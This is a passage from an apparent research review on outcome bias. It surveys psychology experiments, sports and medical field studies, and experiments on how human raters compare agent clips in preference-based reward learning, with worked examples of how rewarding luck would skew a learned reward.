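The replication's results differ from the 1988 results on whether people believe they should consider the outcome. When asked, participants averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 answered 1 or 2. (The paper's discussion describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, which contradicts its own coding.) Even these 44 rated successful decisions 0.75 higher than failed ones, an effect size of 0.64. Participants answered the question after rating the decisions, so some may have been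 defending their ratings. But if most people sincerely think that outcomes should count, asking them to "judge the decision" may not stop them from judging the outcome.

Aiyer and colleagues also looked for reasons for the effect. Participants held decision makers more responsible for successes than for failures (6.01 against 5.51 on a 7-point scale), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. When the operation succeeded, participants were also more inclined to think that most people would have chosen it. In an exploratory analysis, this belief explained about 15% of the outcome effect.

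Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the results don't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. This matters for designing a learner, because the learner would give too much credit to lucky gambles if success raises ratings, and too little to sound gambles that fail if failure lowers them.

### Outcome bias before there is an outcome

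People may also anticipate how they will feel about a decision once they know its result. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) tested whether this anticipation changes what people choose.

Their first study described a raffle with 100 tickets and a $200 gift card as the prize. Participants imagined paying $10 for ten more tickets. This raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, worth $20 on average, so the purchase is a good decision. One group started with 60 tickets and won, and the other started with 30 and lost. The extra tickets didn't change the result for either group. On a scale from 1 to 7, the winners rated the purchase 4.59 on average and the losers rated it 3.18, which is on the bad side of the midpoint. The groups also started with different chances of winning, so the outcome may not account for the whole gap.

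In a second study, 158 people could type "ab" repeatedly to improve their chances of winning real prizes. For a $5 gift card, 110 repetitions raised the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. The gain is the same, yet the odds that a participant agreed to type were 3.45 times as high when the chances were already good. Lewis and Simmons had predicted the opposite before their pilot study. Their explanation is that effort feels justified after a win and wasted after a loss, so people prefer to make it when they expect to win. They model the amount a person will pay as

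(1 − w) × improvement in expected prize + w × expected prize after the improvement

where w is the weight on the prospect of a good outcome. In their example, w is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Such a person pays $2.60 to go from 80% to 90%, and $1.20 to go from 10% to 20%.

This complicates one fix for the problem of safe and risky actions, which is to let raters compare gambles with stated odds. The fix assumes that raising the chance of a prize by ten percentage points has the same value whatever the starting chance. A learner that divided each payment by the ten points gained would infer that the prize is worth $26 from the first answer and $12 from the second, so it would misestimate the prize's value even though the raters knew the odds exactly.

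### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is a separate error that often occurs together with outcome bias. It is the tendency to overestimate, after learning what happened, how likely the event was beforehand. A person with hindsight bias thinks the patient's death was foreseeable, whereas a person with outcome bias can accept that the risk was 8% and still rate the decision lower because the patient died. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to isolate outcome bias.

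When people aren't told the odds, hindsight bias can explain much of the effect of outcomes on their judgments. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes there will be no flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. Either nothing happens, or a sudden flood kills a worker and his two children. Participants who read the second ending thought a flood had been more likely, and they found the farmer more negligent and more blameworthy. Statistically, the higher perceived risk and negligence accounted for most of the effect on blame but only about a third of the effect on deserved punishment, so punishment seems to respond to the harm itself.

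*Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) found no such chain. It asked 282 people in Britain and Germany about the 2012 Games and the earlier decision to hold them in London. People who thought the Games had gone well rated the decision more highly, and so did those who thought a good result had been foreseeable, but neither effect explained the other. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because everyone had seen the same Games and the researchers could only correlate opinions. Nobes and colleagues (2023) also trace much of the effect of outcomes on blame to perceived negligence, and discuss whether people are making a hindsight error or updating their beliefs sensibly. When a story leaves the risk vague, these are hard to tell apart, for the reason Baron and Hershey gave.

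The two biases would affect a learner differently. Suppose a rater in the safe/risky task, with r_win = 11 and a 50% chance of winning, tries to judge decisions but has hindsight bias. After a winning clip, the rater believes the chance of winning was 60%, so the gamble seems worth 6.6 − 4 = 2.6. After a losing clip, the rater believes it was 40%, so the gamble seems worth 4.4 − 6 = −1.6. With logistic errors, the rater picks the gamble over the safe choice 93% of the time after a winning clip and 17% after a losing one, or 55% overall, compared with 62% for a rater without the bias. The learner still finds the better action here, but it needs more labels. Convincing the rater of the true odds would remove this error, but it would not help with a rater who already accepts the odds and simply prefers winning clips.

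### Two cases side by side

In reward learning from comparisons, raters see two segments at once. Psychologists call this joint evaluation, and they call it separate evaluation when each person sees only one case. The experiments have produced conflicting results about which format makes outcomes influence judgments more, probably because they used different kinds of pairs.

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, gave participants two stories that differ only in luck. In each, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth's son is still standing where she left him. People who read only one story judged Anna more harshly than Beth. When people read both stories together, the vast majority found the two mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong, although outcomes still affected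 punishment more than the other judgements. Kneer and Skoczeń likewise found a much larger effect of outcomes when different people judged each ending than when the same people judged both.

Outcome bias does not always shrink when the same people rate both versions of a decision. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, participants rated a doctor's decision from 1 to 7. Good outcomes raised ratings by 0.37 to 0.48 points when the same people rated both versions and by 0.42 to 0.54 when different people did. This may be partly because participants rated the two versions at different points in a questionnaire instead of comparing them directly. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a design that separates the versions further, in which subjects rate ten decisions and then, a week later, the same ten with different outcomes.

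Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in *Overcoming the outcome bias*. Their two cases differed in intentions as well as luck. One person had fair intentions and got an unfavourable result, and the other had selfish intentions and got a favourable one. Participants gave outcomes more weight when they evaluated the two people together than when they evaluated them separately, although the researchers had expected joint evaluation to draw attention to intentions. The same happened when participants recommended how to divide funds between investment managers. Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, has had other papers retracted over problems with their data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled the data for joint work, the other three authors state that she did not collect or handle the data for this paper.

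Together, these results suggest that comparing two cases makes luck easy to see when only the outcomes differ. When the actions differ too, the outcomes may be easier to compare than the actions. In the safe/risky task, a winning gamble paired with a losing one is like Anna and Beth, and many raters might call it a tie if the interface lets them. A gamble paired with the safe choice is like the pairs in Sezer and colleagues' experiments. A learner choosing between gambling and playing safe depends mainly on this second kind of pair, so the reassuring finding applies to the pairs that matter less for its choice.

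This is an extrapolation, since selfishness is a different failing from taking a bad risk, and blaming a mother is a different task from choosing the better clip. The forced choice could also increase outcome bias. Someone who sees almost no difference between two decisions may give them equal ratings, but without a tie option they have to pick one, and the outcome is an obvious tie-breaker.

### What has reduced the bias

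Kneer and Skoczeń compared three remedies for hindsight bias. Some participants estimated the probability of harm before learning what happened, and others thought about how events could have turned out differently. Both remedies helped somewhat, but outcomes still affected the judgements. An expert's statement of the actual risk worked best. For clips of an agent, an equivalent would be to print the action's success rate, which the designers can often estimate from their logs, under the video.

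Baron and Hershey's subjects were told the odds and still showed outcome bias, so stating the odds can't be the whole remedy. Sezer and colleagues reduced the bias in joint evaluation by drawing participants' attention to intentions before they learned the outcomes. A rating interface could do something similar by pausing both clips at the moment of decision, asking which choice looks better, and then playing the rest, though none of these experiments tested that on clips.

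Simply warning people about outcome bias seems to reduce it less. Many of Baron and Hershey's subjects admitted afterwards that outcomes had influenced them against their own principles, and the students in Experiment 5 were taking a course on decision-making.

Cutting each clip before the result appears would hide luck from the raters entirely, but their labels would then depend on their forecasts and would no longer reflect how bad a crash is.

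## Field studies of people who judge others' decisions

Most subjects in the laboratory experiments were students or online volunteers, and little depended on their ratings. Coaches and medical reviewers have more practice at judging decisions, and a coach who judges badly can lose games or a job. If experience or real stakes removed outcome bias, designers could hope to remove it in raters through training or financial incentives.

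Outside the laboratory, outcomes are often fair evidence of skill, since the winning team has usually played better. Field researchers therefore look for cases where only chance separated success from failure.

### Winning and losing by one point

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) used professional basketball games with close final scores. An NBA coach names five starting players for each game and can change them for the next. The comparison covers more than 20,000 games, and Price describes it in *The Blame Game*, an article for Behavioral Scientist.

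The researchers sort the games by final margin, from heavy defeats to big wins, and calculate for each margin how often the coach changed the starters in the next game. Coaches made the most changes after big losses and far fewer after comfortable wins, which is reasonable, because a team that loses by 20 points has probably played badly. But the frequency of changes also dropped suddenly between one-point losses and one-point wins. These results are only two points apart, so a coach who used only the information in the score would respond to them almost identically. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starters after a close loss than after a close win.

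This jump is evidence of bias only if the narrow losers were no worse than the narrow winners. Price reports that teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one had nearly identical win rates in the five games before and the five games after. The number of games also changes fairly smoothly from one margin to the next, as expected if teams can't control whether they narrowly win or lose. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. In the terms used for clips, it compares cases with about the same regret and different luck.

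A second test uses free throws, the unopposed shots that players take after a foul. A coach has almost no influence on how well the opponents shoot them, and betting markets can't predict it, so it shouldn't affect his choice of starters. Yet when the opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, a difference of 2.5 points at about 25 free throws per game, the coach was slightly more likely to change his starters, by about half a percentage point.

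The coaches had strong reasons to decide well. According to Brigham Young University, where the three economists worked, their model suggests that the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, and no coach in the sample was immune. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some cases it had weakened over time.

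Some of this may be because coaches change the line-up to placate the owner or the fans, without believing that the old one was wrong. That explanation is less plausible for ratings. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, applied the narrow-margin design to coaches' ratings of individual professional football players. Coaches gave sharply lower ratings after narrow losses than after narrow wins, and three times as many players left after the losses.

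### Off the post and over the wall

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied single shots in football (soccer) rather than team results. They took more than 13,000 shots that hit the post or crossbar, and compared those that went in with those from similar positions that stayed out. A difference of a few centimetres decides which way the ball bounces. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2019), where Page worked, the scorers and non-scorers did not differ significantly in average performance. But the scorers got more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. A lucky goal helped a player more if it was critical to the result, or if the player was up and coming rather than established.

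*Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?*, on the website American Soccer Analysis, reports that players who had scored a big chance played 67 minutes on average in the next game, while players who had missed one played 61. This is weaker evidence of bias, because converting a big chance takes some skill, whereas a ball rebounding in off the post is mostly luck.

Yashiki (2025), in *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak*, ran a similar study using radar data from Major League Baseball. He examined 15,703 balls that came down within 20 feet of the outfield wall between 2015 and 2019. There were 8,449 home runs, the best result a batter can get, and fielders caught the other 7,254, which put the batter out. Batters who hit a home run were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game than batters whose ball was caught. The effect shrank over time but lasted for at least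 ten games.

The two groups were equally likely to have started the game in question and the game before it, so managers did not already favour the lucky batters. The groups had also hit similar numbers of home runs earlier that season, averaging 8.76 and 8.82. However, a ball that clears the wall by 20 feet was probably hit better than one that falls just short, so the outcome may carry a little information about the batter.

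### Bad luck and good luck

All these comparisons are between a success and a failure, so, like the surgery experiments, they leave open whether judges reward the lucky or punish the unlucky. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) has a neutral point for comparison. It examines when clubs in the top five European football leagues dismissed their coaches. It measures luck as the number of key opposing players who had been out injured in a team's matches so far that season, minus the league median. Facing weakened opponents improves a team's results, but the coach doesn't cause the injuries.

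The data contain 149 dismissals in 14,458 team performances, about 1% per match. An increase in luck of one standard deviation, about 1.6 injured opponents, lowered the chance of dismissal by 28% of its usual level, or by 22% without controls such as the coach's share of wins. Because the 28% estimate holds the share of wins constant, it is unclear how luck affected the board's decisions. It may have done so through draws or narrower defeats.

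Bad luck accounted for nearly all of the effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad luck raised the chance of dismissal by 36%. The paper reports 52%, but the numbers it multiplies give 36%. Good luck had no detectable effect. This difference may be specific to dismissals rather than true of judgement in general, since a board can sack an unlucky coach but has no equally dramatic way to reward a lucky one.

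If raters of clips punished bad luck without rewarding good luck, the learner would become too cautious. Suppose a rater in the safe/risky task with r_win = 11 judges decisions, but marks a losing gamble down by 2 and adds nothing for a win. With logistic errors, this rater picks the gamble over the safe choice 62% of the time after a win and 18% after a loss, or 40% overall. A learner that scores only actions then wrongly plays safe. If the rater also added 2 for a win, the rater would pick the gamble 55% of the time overall, and the learner would correctly gamble. Punishing only bad luck can therefore do more damage than a larger bias that also rewards good luck.

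Luck affected club boards' decisions more when their team was under pressure, meaning that it was placed lower than it finished the season before. For a team level with its previous finish, each injured opponent fewer than the median raised the chance of dismissal by about 0.5 percentage points per match. For a team five places lower, the increase was about 1.3 points. Jedelhauser and colleagues also found this pattern in a model of relative risk. That makes it less likely that the difference arose only because struggling teams sack more coaches anyway, which would give almost any cause of dismissal a larger effect in percentage points. The study appeared in a journal the next year as *Does performance pressure accentuate outcome bias?* (2025).

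Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, reaches a similar conclusion. He examined managers whom clubs in the same leagues replaced during the seasons from 2017/18 to 2024/25. He measured underlying performance with expected goals, which value each shot by its chance of scoring, and with the points that bookmakers' odds predicted. Clubs reacted more to recent results than to these measures. Erasmus School of Economics, in *Irrational managerial changes remain the norm in Europe’s top football leagues*, attributes the improvement that often follows a sacking to chance. An unlucky team's results tend to improve whoever is in charge, so the board's decision appears to have worked. This could help explain why clubs keep reacting to results despite their experience.

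### Doctors who review other doctors

Medical reviewers judge finished work, as raters of clips do, whereas sports coaches choose who will play next. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. Reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Even these experts were influenced by the outcome, though that may have been reasonable, since a worse injury could be evidence of an error that the summary left out.

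Doctors do not always show the effect. In a survey based on malpractice cases, primary care physicians said whether the patient should have seen a specialist. Changing what later happened to the patient hardly altered their answers, but changing the patient's condition at the first visit altered them a lot. This may be because the physicians had to choose an action, which directs attention to what was known at the time, while Caplan and colleagues asked people to judge someone else's work. If so, raters might judge better if asked "which move would you have made here?" instead of "which clip is better?". No experiment has tested this on clips.

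For reviews of diagnostic errors, PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends the simpler precaution of having an independent panel assess the process in a structured way without learning the outcome.

### Paying for luck

Economists have recreated the relationship between employer and worker in experiments with money, which lets them control what the employer knows. In *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) let the employer see exactly how much effort the worker had made. The result depended partly on luck, which still affected the employers' judgements. Because the employers could see the effort, this is a cleaner test than any of the field studies, though the task was artificial. The bias also weakened the workers' incentive to try, because effort was no longer reliably rewarded.

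Brownback and Kuhn then tried two remedies, and neither worked. Employers who could choose whether to learn about the luck did not avoid the information that misled them. Independent third parties, who had no stake in the outcome, were no better judges. Raters are in the same position as these third parties, so their distance from the task will probably not protect them. A rating interface also cannot rely on raters to skip the part of a clip that shows the result.

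The bias can outweigh an explicit instruction. In *Good decision vs. good results* (König-Kersting and colleagues, 2021), investors stated how much they wanted a financial agent to invest. They were more satisfied with an agent who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost.

Moritz Loewenfeld ran an experiment, guided by a simple model, on how employers' rewards affect agents' choices. The model predicts that employers can end up rewarding the worse option if it usually pays more than the alternative. For example, suppose one die roll determines what two options pay. Option A pays 3.1, 1.1 or 2.1 on a low, middle or high roll, and option B pays 1, 2 or 3. The three rolls are equally likely, and A's prizes, ranked by size, are each 0.1 higher than B's, so A is better. But B pays more on middle and high rolls, which come up two times out of three.

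When raters compare clips of the two agents and prefer the larger result, they pick A 67% of the time if each clip has its own random events, but B 67% of the time if the designers run both agents through the same events. Replaying the same events therefore reverses the learned preference here, although it looks like a way to make comparisons fair.

### What makes the bias smaller

Experience reduces the bias a little at most. In Yashiki's baseball data, the home-run effect is about 8 percentage points for a new manager and falls by 0.3 points with each year in the job, so it would be about 5 after ten years. The decline is statistically significant in only some versions of his analysis. His charts also contradict it, because their labels put the larger effect among the more experienced managers. Either the labels are swapped or the finding is fragile. Even if the decline is real, managers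 may not have learned anything, since clubs could have kept the less biased ones.

Better information has stronger support as a way to reduce outcome bias. Ferguson found less of the bias in evaluations that drew on more complete objective measures of a player's performance. In the replication of the basketball study, the bias weakened over time. Yashiki relates this to the spread of data and advanced analytics, which fits Ferguson's result but does not test it. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments in which people gave skill and effort too much credit and randomness too little. Information about the odds could correct that mistake, though it would not have helped the employers in Brownback and Kuhn's study.

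### From coaches to raters of clips

The field studies make it unlikely that skilled or well-paid raters would be free of outcome bias, but they are much weaker evidence about how large the bias would be. A five-point change in a player's chance of starting a baseball game can't be converted into a share of wrong labels, because most players would keep their places whatever the manager thought of one hit.

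The effect of luck may be larger when people rate clips. A coach can weigh one lucky goal against months of other evidence about a player. The effect was stronger for up-and-coming players, whom coaches knew less about, and for evaluations that used less complete measures. A rater who watches two seconds of an unfamiliar agent knows less than any of these judges. However, clip raters have no fans to placate and no job at risk, so they lack one motive that may lead coaches to act on luck.

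Paying raters for accuracy requires knowing the correct answer. In a simulated task, designers can calculate regret and pay raters for choosing the clip with less of it, but then they hardly need raters. In other tasks, the obvious substitute is to pay raters for agreeing with each other, but this rewards the bias if most of them favour lucky clips.

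## What people judge when they compare clips of an agent

The surgery cases, roulette bets and coaching records suggest that many raters will reward luck, but nobody in those studies was labelling clips for a learning algorithm. Knox et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. did collect such labels, from online workers who compared clips of simple grid games. The researchers told the workers what everything in each game was worth, so the true rewards were known and the researchers could check which score best predicted the workers' choices.

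### A delivery van on a grid

In the game Knox and colleagues built, a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid of streets. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the run. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin on a square gives back $1, and a roadblock costs another $1. Coins stay where they are, and at best they cancel the cost of driving.

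The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their instructions gave every reward as an amount of money and said the goal was the best financial result for the van. They first drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then twice on the map used for the comparisons. Each rater then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

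They also left out most of the people. Of 143 workers, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the rules, and 35 others had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 comparisons. The results therefore describe the third of the workers who understood the game best, or at least paid the most attention.

Knox and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss from reward learning to measure how well each model predicts the labels, averaging it over comparisons they had not used to fit the models. The last column converts this loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the rater's answer.

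| Model of the rater | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mix of start value, reward and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

No model predicts the labels well, partly because each "same" answer gives any model a loss of at least 0.693, which limits how low the average loss can go. Regret still achieves 83% of the fitted mix's improvement over a coin toss, while summed reward achieves 50%. Adding a chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models.

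The fitted mix scores each clip as −0.18 times the value of the start state, plus 0.34 times the reward within the clip, plus 0.32 times the value of the end state. Summed reward would put all the weight on the reward within the clip, and regret would weight the three parts equally, with a minus sign on the start. The raters were closer to regret. They cared about where the van ended up almost as much as the reward it collected on the way, but gave the starting point only about half the weight that regret assigns it.

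The end value matters for pairs like the two walkers, who earned the same reward although one headed towards the goal and the other away from it. Suppose two vans start in the same place on ordinary road, and one drives three squares towards the destination while the other drives three squares away. The first van ends up in a position worth $6 more, so the fitted weights predict that raters prefer its clip 87% of the time (0.32 × 6 = 1.92, and logistic(1.92) = 0.87). In a separate check that doesn't depend on the fitted formula, raters comparing pairs with the same gap in summed reward tended to choose the clip with the larger improvement in state value (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

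Knox and colleagues also trained learners on the labels. With about 18 to 90 labels, a learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy more often than one that assumed summed rewards. With 181 or more, both always found one, though the regret learner's policies earned slightly more in nearly every case. The choice of pairs favoured the summed-reward learner. It had done worse than random moves after the first round of data collection, so Knox and colleagues collected a second round of pairs chosen to help it. In many of these pairs, one clip reaches the end of the run before the other, so the label indicates whether an extra move is good or bad.

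None of this shows whether the raters judged decisions or outcomes. The van always goes where its driver steers it, so a rater who judges whether the driver chose well gives the same labels as one who judges whether the van is now better off. Regret and the change in expected return therefore both give a loss of 0.573.

The start weight hints at one kind of luck that exists even here, a good starting position. Suppose two vans each make three perfect moves, but one starts ten squares nearer the destination. Neither makes a mistake, so their regret is equal. With the fitted weights, the nearer van scores 10 × (0.32 − 0.18) = 1.4 higher, and raters would prefer its clip 80% of the time. This is a calculation from average weights, and Knox and colleagues did not test such pairs separately. But it fits the experiments on outcome bias, in which people credited decision makers with advantages that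 came from chance.

### Three ways to steer raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether designers can get raters to follow the score their learner assumes. The raters keep the same goals and change only how they turn them into choices. The April 2026 version reports three interventions and two follow-up experiments.

They measured success by the cross-entropy loss of the labels under the score that raters were supposed to follow, and by accuracy, which is easier to interpret. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the rater chose the clip with the better score.

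Mechanical Turk workers compared van clips by answering "Which shows better behavior?". One group of 39 saw each clip's summed reward, labelled "score", and another group of 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". A control group of 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told the workers to use the numbers. Designers can't show these numbers in a real project, since computing them requires the true reward function, but the experiment shows how much they can change raters' judgments.

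Workers from the website Prolific learned to calculate one of the scores. They labelled six practice pairs without guidance, studied a worked example, and labelled six more with feedback. They then read about mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a path only because it has earned more so far, and labelled another six. Finally, they labelled 50 pairs on a new map without feedback, answering a question that named the score they had learned. Each group had ten people. The researchers paid $7.50 for this study and $3.75 for one without the training, in line with a pilot in which training doubled the time needed.

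Nine people per group labelled van clips after the ordinary introduction to the game. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?". The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

One follow-up trained people in the van game and then had them label clips from a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth through asteroid fields. The other repeated the question study in a version of the van game with chance events. The table gives the accuracies and, in the last column, the p-value for the difference in loss.

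| Intervention | Score to follow | Accuracy, control group | Accuracy, steered group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% | below 0.01 |
| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | below 0.01 |
| Training | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% | below 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | below 0.01 |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% | below 0.01 |
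| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | above 0.05 |
| Question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% | below 0.05 |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | 0.69 |
| Question, with chance events | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Question, with chance events | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | 0.41 |

Raters in the control groups were not steered. In all four experiments without chance events, regret fits their labels 7 to 15 percentage points better than summed reward does. The control groups of the training study and the question study followed the same procedure with different people, and their accuracies differ by only about one point. This is good evidence that people who understand a game consider what would happen after the clip ends.

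Showing workers a number had a large effect, although they were free to ignore it. Part of the gain may come from differences in the pairs each group saw. The second round of data collection added pairs in which one clip ends early, and these make up 46% of the labels in the summed-reward group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. When a clip ends early because the agent reached its destination, the better clip is easy to spot. Still, the rise of 20 to 27 points is probably too large to be explained entirely by the difference in pairs.

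Clips from games often include a running score, and the result suggests that raters who see one may start to judge by it. If a lucky move has just raised the score, seeing it makes them more likely to reward the luck.

### Where training and wording failed

Training in regret raised accuracy by less than training in summed reward, partly because untrained raters already followed regret more closely. When people moved on to the spaceship game, the training no longer brought their labels closer to regret. Even so, a learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy more often with these labels than with the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the labels did not shift because learning the calculation and then a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the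 summed-reward group. The regret group also rated its own ability to work out the score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the summed-reward group.

Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but a rating of 2.4 is still on the easy side of the scale. The ability ratings suggest a simpler explanation, that raters can sum three rewards in a moment but have to plan a route through an unfamiliar map to find the best possible final score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, but haven't tested this.

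Raters nonetheless agreed more often with the regret rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in regret rated their agreement with the rule they had learned at an average of 6.3 in the van game and 6.6 in the follow-up. People trained in summed reward, the rule that raters follow most easily, averaged 4.2 and 4.8.

Labels that closely follow summed rewards can also be less useful. When a learner that assumed summed rewards trained on the labels from the summed-reward group, it often failed to find a near-optimal policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the selection of clips, since few pairs had one clip that ended early. The learner did better after they added 50 artificial labels for such pairs. In a game with gambles, carefully training people to add up rewards could also bring back the problem of noise-free labels, which don't show how large the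 rewards are.

The wording of the question had a smaller effect. Asking about "immediate outcomes" raised the fit to summed reward by about ten points. Asking about "better decision-making" had no measurable effect, and accuracy fell by about one point. The paper's summary table marks this result as a trend in the expected direction, which is true of the loss but not of the accuracy. People may already consider the quality of the driving when asked "Which path do you prefer?", or the new wording may not be good enough. The researchers proposed the questions themselves and chose among them by a ranked vote. They rejected "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?", and nobody has compared these phrasings on raters.

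The groups are small, and the tests make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat each label as independent, although each person in the training and question studies gave up to 50. One person with an unusual habit can therefore affect a tenth of a group's labels. Some of the appendix's p-values for accuracy also can't be right if they refer to the printed percentages. For the rise from 60.0% to 86.3%, the appendix gives 0.049, but with about 500 labels in each group the value should be far below 0.001. For the rise from 68.8% to 75.4%, it gives 0.0025, but the percentages imply about 0.02. The effect sizes are a better guide than the p-values.

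Removing raters is also a problem. In the training study, the quiz and the sheep check removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and summed-reward groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but unequal removal can undo this. In the question study, the checks removed 33 of 60 people, including 13 of the 22 asked about decision-making. The researchers couldn't find a tenth person for that group who passed, so the study has nine people per group.

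### The regret lesson taught outcomes

The two interventions with the largest effects both used the version of regret that is correct only when there are no chance events. For questions about luck, this limitation matters more than the previous one.

In the training study, people learned to pick the path with the higher "biggest possible final score", which is the reward collected so far plus the value of the state where the clip ends. When both clips start in the same state, this score ranks them exactly as the change in expected return does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose it because it is easier to teach, and the choice makes no difference in the ordinary van game.

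What people judge would make a difference in a game with chance events. Suppose a van can enter a tunnel that leads with equal probability to a spot worth $46 or a spot worth $26, or it can stay on the road and reach a spot worth $31. Either move costs $1. The tunnel is worth 36 − 1 = $35 on average and the road is worth $30, so the tunnel is the better choice by $5.

| Clip | Biggest possible final score | Regret |
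|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, good exit | $45 | $0 |
| Tunnel, bad exit | $25 | $0 |
| Road | $30 | $5 |

With logistic errors, a rater who judges decisions prefers the tunnel clip to the road clip 99% of the time, whichever exit the van came out of. A rater who follows the lesson almost always prefers the tunnel after the good exit, but prefers the road 99% of the time after the bad one. The lesson would therefore teach raters to reward luck, while the designers believe they have taught regret.

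The "opportunity cost" display has the same flaw. It subtracts the best score still possible after the moves from the best score possible at the start. In the example, the van that came out of the good exit would show an opportunity cost of $35 − $45 = −$10, as if it had done better than the best decision.

The high agreement ratings for the regret rule are ambiguous for the same reason. People agreed that the better path is the one with the higher possible final score, but in a game without chance, they may have been approving of good decisions or good results.

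### The tunnel experiment

Only the second version of the question study separates decisions from outcomes. In this version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added the tunnels with random exits to the van game, with no extra penalty for entering one. Entering is a good gamble when the van is far from the destination, because it will probably end up closer, but a bad one when the van is already near. On the map used for the labels, entering either of the two leftmost tunnels is the best action, and entering either of the two rightmost is a mistake.

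In the paper's example pair, the left clip has the better ending and the right clip has the better decisions. The caption mistakenly lists the change in expected return as favouring both clips. By the paper's definitions, that model favours the left clip, and only regret favours the right.

Three groups of ten people compared clips from this game. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The third group, for the outcome model, answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which should make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it earned. Everything else followed the question study. People saw their score so far while learning the game, but they didn't practise labelling by a score or see numbers during the comparisons.

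The control group's labels fit the change in expected return in 67.8% of cases and regret in 65.9%. The difference is about nine labels out of at most 500, and the paper doesn't test it, so it is only weak evidence that untrained raters leaned slightly towards outcomes.

Probably far fewer than 500 labels are informative. The two models can disagree only if the van enters a tunnel in at least one of the clips, since otherwise there is no luck to judge. In the question study, most clips consisted of three random moves. If the tunnel clips did too, then with four tunnels on a grid of 100 squares, the van enters a tunnel in about one clip in nine, and so in at most one pair in five. That leaves at most 100 pairs per group, and the models agree on some of those as well. If they disagreed on 40, a lead of nine or ten labels would mean that raters sided with the outcome about 25 times and with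 the decision about 15. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

The measured accuracy could also depend on how ties are counted. When two clips show the same good decision with different exits, their regret is equal, so the regret rule doesn't predict which one people will prefer. If ties count as errors, the regret rule loses accuracy on the pairs that differ only in luck.

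Neither question reliably moved the labels towards its target. Labels from the group asked which path to "start with" fit the change in expected return in 69.4% of cases, up from 67.8%. Labels from the group asked to judge decision-making fit regret in 61.2% of cases, down from 65.9%, although the loss moved slightly in the intended direction. With ten people per group, this drop could easily be due to chance, but the result can't support a claim that the question made people judge decisions as regret defines them.

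One difference was statistically significant. The labels from the "start with" group fit regret better than the control group's labels did, as measured by loss (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in the appendix). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had not meant that question to have this effect, but they read the result as evidence that the wording of a question can move people towards judging by regret.

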